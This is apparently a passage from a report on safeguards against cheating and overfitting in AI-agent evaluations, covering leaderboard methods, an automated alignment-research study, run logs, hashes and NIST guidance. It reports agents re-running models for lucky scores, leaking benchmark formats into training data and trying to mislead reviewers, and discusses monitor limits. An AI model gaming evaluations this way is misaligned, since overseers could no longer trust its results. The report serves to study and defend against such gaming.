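The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so on a large test even thousands of them raise the error bound only modestly. On a small test the guarantee is very weak. With 100 submissions and 1,000 messages, even the best choice of η guarantees only that the error is below about 33 points, with 95% confidence. The simulated attack suggests that the real error is usually much smaller.

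A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data as s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation, across those items, of the difference between the new submission's errors and those of the previous best. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 8% of 1,000 messages, the margin is about 0.9 points. Replaying 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle with this version gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder helps.

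The drawback is that an agent doesn't see small real gains until they add up to more than the margin. This may matter little in practice, since Bertran and colleagues found that agents did as well when they learned only whether a model beat the best so far. The method can also fail when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company should therefore use one Ladder for a whole project, including any helper agents. The last score released is still the best of many, so it doesn't replace the final test.

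### Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

A project from Anthropic's fellows programme, published in August 2026, combined many of these rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train faults out of small open language models. The ten faults included deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method went through the same steps:

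1. The agent writes a short paper that describes the method and contains no results. The system freezes the paper before the agent sees any score.
2. An AI reviewer reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper. If the agent edits the code, it needs a new approval.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes and passes it to a separate evaluator.
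4. The evaluator tests the model on three to five benchmarks. The agent was told their names but never sees the questions, and it gets back only summary scores.
5. The evaluator also tests general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualifies the method if any of them has clearly declined.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark. If a method achieves 50% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, its score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 33%. An agent therefore can't make up for a failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

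For each fault, the researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents never saw. The highest-ranked method beat the original model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, though for some faults the hidden benchmark was a different part of a benchmark that the agents were optimising for.

The capability check was much weaker. It disqualified a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but not a smaller decline.

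Comparing the two models question by question would detect smaller losses without adding questions. If only one of the models succeeds on 20% of 200 questions, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a fall of more than about six points would be statistically significant.

The safeguards also didn't stop agents from trying to cheat. After the runs, AI monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky repeat reached the top three on its leaderboard, though it wasn't the method the researchers reported. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer.

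Approval in advance doesn't prevent such repeats, because the approved code hasn't changed. The evaluator could average all scores for the same code, so that each repeat makes the score more accurate rather than giving the agent another chance at a lucky high score. An agent could get round this by changing an unimportant setting, so the evaluator should also group near-identical methods.

Even without deliberate repeats, the winner for each fault was the best of roughly 150 methods scored on benchmarks of about 200 examples each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this selection inflates the winner's score. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so they treat it as validation data for that choice. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that puts the model through newly invented conversations, and they did not use its results to select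 anything.

The agents, the reviewers and the monitor that confirmed cases of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed the same things. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could choose among runs or tamper with the scoring. The agents may also have damaged abilities that no benchmark measured.

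### Registers, logs and fingerprints

A run register takes the least effort of these safeguards. The scheduler numbers every run before it starts, and the final report has to account for every number. If the classifier report lists runs 1 to 14 and 16, a reader can ask about run 15. The register fails when an agent does several runs inside one job or uses a machine it reserved earlier, as in the invented case, so the harness should number each training run, not only each job.

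The run log should be append-only so that the agent can't alter past entries, though this takes some extra storage. The harness has to write the log, because an agent that writes its own entries can still leave something out.

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, shows whether anyone has changed the tests. It is a short string that a standard program computes from a file of any length, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. Before the agent starts, the company puts the 200 regression tests, their data and the scoring code into one file and publishes its hash. If someone later lowers a required accuracy from 78% to 70%, the file's hash no longer matches the published one, even though every test has kept its name.

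Publishing a fingerprint takes seconds and reveals nothing about the contents unless they are easy to guess. Suppose the company secretly picks four of its 20 benchmarks for the final test and publishes the fingerprint of the list. The agent could compute the fingerprints of all 4,845 possible lists and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. A fingerprint can't show that the tests were good, or that the company didn't publish several fingerprints and later reveal only the most convenient list.

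Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code but only 38% released the seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Public records can help people find faults that nobody was looking for at the time. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, where agents could find solutions in a project's version history. Because the leaderboard hosts the agents' logs, others could later check how much this had affected the results.

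### What NIST, other institutes and journals ask for

Official guidance is recent, and much of it is still in draft. CAISI published its practices against evaluation cheating on 28 November 2025 and updated them on 2 December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* then invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, summarises the first two practices as defining the evaluation's objective and then selecting benchmarks that meet it. Following this order would make it harder for an agent to fit its objective to its results.

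In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation, NAAIMES (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guidance does not cover evaluations of agents, but it says many of its practices also apply to them and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from the evaluation group METR for more detail.

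NIST has also started to run hidden tests itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that NIST's new programme will grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, models can't see the data in advance, and the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text. Developers can't choose favourable questions for such a test, but they can still leave the result out of their announcements. On 24 November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). None of these documents is a regulation.

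Vaccaro proposes that journals and conferences encourage or require preregistration for experiments with AI agents. At a minimum, researchers would say whether they had preregistered a study and, if not, why. Reviewers would ask how many versions of the experiment the researchers had tried. She also suggests that funding agencies make preregistration a condition of their grants, as some already do for clinical trials.

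In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that publishers require a runnable copy of every analysis, which reviewers' agents would try to break. To show the need, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey and opposite goals. One looked for a link between higher vitamin D levels and fewer symptoms of depression, and found a small one (p = 0.0006). The other tried to show there was no link, and reported p = 0.855.

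The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen a less precise analysis and presented its uncertain result as a lack of association. A reviewer could have seen this from the published intervals, but would need the runnable copies to see how the estimate changes under analyses that neither agent reported.
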